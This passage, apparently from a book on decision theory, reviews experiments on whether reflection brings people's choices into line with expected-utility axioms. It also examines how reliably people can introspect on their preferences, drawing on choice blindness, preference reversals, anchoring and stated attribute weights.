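People's behavior in the last stage was less one-sided. There were 240 classified violations, each involving one person and one axiom. In 73 of them, the person changed their choices to obey the axiom. In 49, the person withdrew their earlier support for the axiom and kept breaking it. In the remaining 118, the person had never supported the axiom and was still breaking it at the end. If those 118 are excluded, only about 40% of the other 122 violations were intentional.

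Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants only about rules they had chosen, so people like this never had a chance to revise. Leaving out those who rejected the axioms from the start is a serious gap in a study of whether people accept them. In the study by Herweg and colleagues, people who rejected an axiom could end up among the 118 by doing nothing, but so could people who didn't follow the diagram or wanted to leave.

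The display mattered too. When Herweg and colleagues showed 112 other people the same lotteries with the prizes listed in order, nobody violated dominance. This suggests that many of the earlier violations happened because people found the lotteries hard to compare. It isn't proof, because the simpler display also removed the reason for regret by hiding which prizes a person would miss. Violations of the other axioms were still mostly intentional.

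### Finding a preference or making one

People who revise a choice may be uncovering a preference they had all along, forming a new one, or doing what they think the experimenter wants. The opposite axioms are a good check on the last possibility. People do not defer to just any rule when they decide which rules they want, or when they reconcile their choices with transitivity. For independence, though, the online results could still be explained by deference, or by a general habit of following whatever rule one has picked.

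Another precaution is not to mention a rule at all. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. Without showing the students any axioms, the researchers described the same decision in several ways, pointed out where a student's answers conflicted, and invited the student to reconsider. On average, the new answers were more consistent with almost all the axioms tested. However, telling students that two of their answers conflict already hints that the answers should match.

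Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people divide budgets between risky assets, then showed them their earlier decisions and let them revise, without mentioning any inconsistency. Herweg and colleagues report that studies of this kind generally find that people move closer to expected utility when they reconsider. Deference can't easily explain this, since nobody has told the participants what consistency would require. But a second look also lets people correct slips, such as misreading a price, which makes them look more consistent whether or not they care about any axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that without an explicit rule, we can't tell whether the first or the second answer is closer to what the person wants.

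If reflection uncovers preferences that people already had, they should reach the same preferences whichever argument they read. But in the Osnabrück results, some participants moved towards Savage's view or Allais's depending on which argument the researchers showed them. Those who didn't switch may already have had a settled view about guarantees, but so many people switched that some of them were probably making up their minds for the first time.

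One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants described something similar. The choices that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and this person changed them all to follow the rule. Here the axiom seems to have settled an open question. That may be a good use of an axiom, and it fits Shafer's view that people construct their preferences as they work through a decision. But if so, the revised choice is not evidence that the first one was a mistake, because the person had no earlier preference that the first choice could have misrepresented.

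Lasting change would be better evidence. In Columbus, Osnabrück and Bonn, people revised their choices in the same session, within an hour and a half of making them. If people who accept Savage's argument still obey the axiom a month later, in new problems and without a reminder, the axiom has become part of how they choose. If they go back to Allais's choices, the experimenters may have measured only the brief effect of reading a persuasive paragraph.

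### Reflecting and still disagreeing

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after someone explained the analysis to them. By this standard, people who keep Allais's choices after reading Savage's argument are rational. This awkwardly includes people who keep them because they didn't understand the argument. The standard is also personal, so the same pair of choices can be irrational for Savage but not for Allais.

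Some critics reply, correctly, that experiments can't settle what is rational, since a good argument is still good if most students reject it. But the defence of expected utility by reflection relied on a prediction that people would side with the axioms once they saw the conflict. If they don't, a defender can still argue that they ought to, but must rely on the argument alone.

The defender could also follow Mongin's suggestion and give more weight to people who think carefully. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study comes closest to testing this. Its participants took a short exam of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among those with below-average scores, 36% resolved a conflict by changing their choices to fit independence and 17% by dropping the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who dropped the axiom also took longer before their first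 click, 41 seconds compared with 28. They may have been confused or nearly indifferent, but these results don't support the idea that more careful people side with independence.

Reflection more often brings people's preferences into line with the other axioms. Most people want their preferences to be transitive, and many revise them when they see that they are circular, but they don't revise them to fit the opposite rule. Someone who reflects on the deer and the garden will learn something about what they value, whatever they think of independence. But without independence, the theorem doesn't guarantee a utility function whose average ranks all of a person's lotteries.

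A person who understands Savage's table and keeps both of Allais's choices has therefore used the method properly and reached a different conclusion from Savage. Their reasoning is less convenient, because someone who cares about guarantees has to consider all hundred tickets, while Savage could settle both choices by considering only eleven.

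## How reliable is introspection about one's own preferences?

Someone who sticks with both of Allais's choices may say they value a guarantee for its own sake. Perhaps they do, or perhaps they picked the certain million on impulse and thought of the guarantee only when a researcher asked them to explain. Buchak, Dreier and Mamou would all consult the person when choices don't settle what they prefer, so it matters how well people know their own preferences.

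People can report what they prefer, how strongly they prefer it, and why. In an example from Grüne's *Rational Causes*, Hans visits his grandmother, and he is fond of both her and her money. Either motive would make sense of the visit, but perhaps only one caused it. Hans could be wrong about which one did and still be right that he would rather visit her than stay at home. He could also be right about that preference without knowing how much money he would give up to go. Grüne rejects introspection in its current form as a way to find out what people prefer, but the best-known evidence against introspection concerns their reasons.

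### Invented reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

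In another of their studies, women read an application for a job as a counsellor. The versions differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgements about the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each one. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect them.

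| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders were just as accurate there. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what influences such judgements. If so, the readers got intelligence right because the shared idea happened to be right, not because they had observed their own thinking.

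Each of these correlations rests on only five details, so chance could have changed it substantially. The researchers also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Such studies show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary life.

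*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, objects that the sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the four pairs and finding that the last one felt best, without knowing why it felt best. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the cause unexplained. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own evaluations, emotions and plans, so their argument does little to undermine Hans's claim that he would rather visit his grandmother.

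### Defending a choice one didn't make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, note that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's article. They propose their own method, *choice blindness*, as a basis for one. It can show that an individual is giving reasons that can't be true, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study shows only that position affected the group's choices.

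*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter sometimes handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even when their later remarks were counted, the estimated detection rate was no more than 26%.

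Many people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices.

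When people are misled into explaining a choice they didn't make, their explanations resemble the ones they give for real choices. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on explanations of real choices too. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that the explanations of real choices are made up, because an invented explanation can resemble a true one.

It is also unclear how many people were fooled. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 17% of the swaps at the time, and 12 people reported at least one. Another 12 described the swaps when asked later, in a questionnaire, whether they had noticed any problems with the task, bringing the total to 75%. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate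 Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents spoke up at once and more than half did when asked afterwards. Some of these later reports may be guesses, but others probably came from people who had been too polite or too uninterested to object.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) sought more direct evidence by measuring the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when the computer showed the wrong picture, whether or not they reported it. The paper concludes that people notice the swaps and keep quiet. This is slightly too strong, because a person's pupils may react to something they aren't aware of. Also, in the first of the two experiments, participants were guessing which photograph others had rated more beautiful in a competition, so the swap didn't contradict their own taste.

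People are more likely to notice that the photograph they chose has been swapped if they first go back over the choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, returned the photograph face down and had an interviewer help the person recall the moment of choosing, including what they had seen and felt. People then detected 80% of the swaps. This shows that careful questions can get much better answers than "Why did you choose her?", but not that people usually know why they chose, since the interview may have strengthened a memory that would otherwise have faded.

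The swaps also had little lasting effect on what people liked. Taya and colleagues had participants rate every face separately after the task, and 25 of them repeated the ratings about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher participants rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
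|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The person explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The person explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen for a while, and explaining a swapped choice weakened it. But on average, people still preferred the face they had first chosen, even on the day of the trick, so their reasons were much easier to manipulate than their preferences.

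### Talking oneself into the wrong poster

Inventing reasons for a preference can do harm when people act on those reasons. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, either of a well-known painting or a humorous one. Before choosing, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while another wrote about something unrelated. About a third of the students who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with about one in twenty of the others. When the researchers phoned three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

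The researchers attribute this to some qualities being easier to put into words than others. A student can easily say what is funny about a poster, but may struggle to say what is good about a Monet. The student then adopts whatever preference the written reasons support, and the original preference returns once the poster has been on the wall for a while. An earlier study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found something similar with strawberry jam. Students who simply rated five jams agreed moderately well with expert tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons.

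These were small studies of minor choices, and they don't show that thinking about a decision generally makes it worse. Jones needed to think about holidays and illness before buying a car, because those were facts he had left out. But if he spends his evening of reflection listing reasons, he may give fuel consumption too much weight because it is easy to describe.

The poster study also counts against the view that people have no real preferences. If the students' first liking came back after three weeks, some preference lasted while their stated reasons changed. On this interpretation, they would have reported their preferences accurately if nobody had asked them to explain.

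### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Many psychologists think that often there is nothing to report. On this view people *construct* a preference while answering a question, so a different question can produce a different preference. Sugden's objection to an inner consistent chooser was similar. The classic evidence is the *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. One of their pairs of bets was

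safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1

long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

When offered a safe bet and a long shot with almost equal average payouts ($3.95 and $3.94), many people choose the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot when told to imagine selling each one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

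Suppose someone chooses the safe bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If the prices are accurate, their preferences are

long shot ∼ $5 ≻ $3.50 ∼ safe bet ≻ long shot,

which is a circle, so no utility function fits. The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money. People start from the $16 they might win and don't reduce it enough for the two-thirds chance of losing. When they choose between the bets, the 99% chance of winning matters more.

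In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They paid people real money and tested several ways to explain the reversals away, but the reversals remained.

Other economists replied that the prices might be misleading even if people have definite preferences. Experimenters usually draw an offer at random and buy the bet from the participant if the offer is at least the stated price. Someone who maximises expected utility does best by stating what the bet is worth to them. But Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, showed in the 1980s that someone who violates independence may do better by stating another price. A reversal could then come from a stable attitude to risk that violates expected utility.

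Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these explanations in 1990. They used a payment method that avoided the problem, and also offered people a sure amount between the two prices, such as $4 in the example above. If a person takes $4 over the long shot, their price of $5 was too high. If they take the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet, their choices go in a circle. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular. In nearly two thirds, the only problem was that people had overpriced the long shot.

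This casts more doubt on stated prices than on preferences, since most people who reversed had made choices that fit a single ranking. An observer who could use only one kind of answer would therefore have a reason to use the choices. But the choices don't necessarily reveal what people really want, because people may also be biased when they choose, for example by giving too much weight to the chance of winning.

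### Prices from a social security number

If people construct prices on the spot, an irrelevant number might affect the prices they give. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in the 2003 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what was the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

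But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this *coherent arbitrariness*, because the order of the prices made sense but their general level depended on the number. In another experiment, they played people an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. The second group later demanded about 50% more than the first, and both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

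An economist who saw only one student's prices would think they came from someone with stable values. Only a comparison with other students would show that the level of the prices was arbitrary. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a person's preference had a definite strength before anybody asked about it.

In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that anchors had only weak effects on the prices people put on goods and lotteries. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect than in the original. Anchors probably affect prices, but usually by less than in the keyboard experiment.

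Someone who believes in stable values can also say that those values are vague. Suppose a student would certainly buy the keyboard at $20 and refuse it at $50, but has no settled view about prices in between. A low number may lead the student to settle near $20 and a high one near $50. The anchor then moves the answer within a range the student already had. The student is like the person with several utility functions who couldn't compare teaching with nursing. This explanation fits both the stable order of the prices and their unstable level, but the range would have to be very wide to explain averages as far apart as $16 and $56.

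Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice, with real consequences and feedback. James Cox and Grether found some support for this the same year. In their experiment, preference reversals became less common after people had bought and sold the bets in repeated auctions. But in 2003 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people in repeated auctions also moved their bids towards the previous market price, even when that price carried no information about what the item was worth to them. People who become more consistent in these auctions may therefore be learning their own values or just copying the market.

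### Stable answers about risk

What people say about their attitudes to risk is more stable than what they do in laboratory tasks, although the evidence so far might suggest trusting actions over words. In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things, and others were laboratory tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Answers to the different questions tended to agree, and a single general score captured much of that agreement. Among 109 people who repeated the measures six months later, the general scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.85. The laboratory tasks agreed poorly with each other and with the questions, and their results were less stable over time.

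In a much larger meta-analysis of 358 measures and 579,114 people, Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues also found in 2025 that self-reports were more stable than behaviour in tasks, though the size of the difference depended on people's age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed so little that the researchers doubt whether they measure the same thing.

A stable self-description can still be inaccurate. Someone who likes to think of themselves as daring may say so every year and never do anything daring. The comparison may also put lottery tasks at a disadvantage, because a person describing their general attitude can draw on years of decisions, while a lottery task records a few minutes. Noisy choices can still come from a fairly stable attitude. If single choices on two occasions correlate at only 0.2, the averages of ten such choices will correlate at 10 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71,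 provided that the errors are independent.

A stable self-report also leaves much of the utility function undetermined. Someone who rates their willingness to take risks as 7 out of 10 could have a u(£50) of 0.55 or 0.65 when u(£100) is 1. The rating may not even reflect utility, because someone who thinks motorcycles are safe can ride one without an unusual taste for danger.

### Can people state their own weights?

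Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested self-reports that are much closer to a utility function. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described in a table of nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers separately estimated from the choices how much each feature had mattered.

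The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to remember, but excluding everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes predicted an average of 0.44, and only 3 of the 147 predicted at least 0.80.

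People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices, as anyone else could. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparing self-reports with observers' guesses. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accurate guesses. The strangers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers may have done better because they remembered earlier choices outside the experiment, but those with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which makes this explanation less likely.

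Participants knew less about how they had combined the features. Only 40% seem to have weighed the features and added them up, as the standard theory assumes, while the rest used shortcuts, such as counting the features on which one home was better. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified their own method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The experiment made introspection fairly easy, because the researchers listed all the features in a table and told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful weren't reliably more accurate. The researchers estimated the weights by assuming that no feature changes the value of another, so their method would miss the preferences of parents who want concert tickets only if they have a babysitter. Still, the experiment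 is good evidence that many people know what they care about when they can see the relevant features.

People also have some knowledge of less obvious influences. In Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, 727 people completed tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, and then said how each had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the real influence at 0.3 to 0.45. These correlations are much higher than the stockings study would suggest, but too low for a person's reports to be used to correct their answers with any confidence.

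### Which utility functions can a self-report rule out?

Self-reports are most useful where choices provide no evidence. For instance, if the person who bet evenly on rain says they would spend the £10 at an outdoor pool, they probably value money less on wet days and think rain is more than 50% likely.

We should be more careful with the numbers. Suppose they say that £10 is worth four times as much to them on a dry day, which would imply an 80% chance of rain. If the true figure could be anywhere from two to six times as much, their probability of rain could be anywhere from 67% to 86%. Their statement is still precise enough to rule out 50%, but not to establish 80%.

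When a person's choices can determine a utility, using their own exact figure may only make the estimate worse. Suppose two choices show that u(£50) is between 0.5 and 0.7, but the value the person states moves from 0.55 to 0.8 when somebody mentions a larger sum first. The stated value is then less informative than the two choices, and a few more choices would be better than asking again. Stated weights for the features of a home are more useful, because an observer can use them to decide where to start when there are too many possible homes to ask about.

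The reasons people give for their choices add the most noise when the options are nearly equal, because there is then little difference for those reasons to describe. Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-most stockings for their finer knit. An observer who adds a taste for that knit to her utility function will predict that she would pay extra for the same pair on the left of the table, but she would probably pass it over there.
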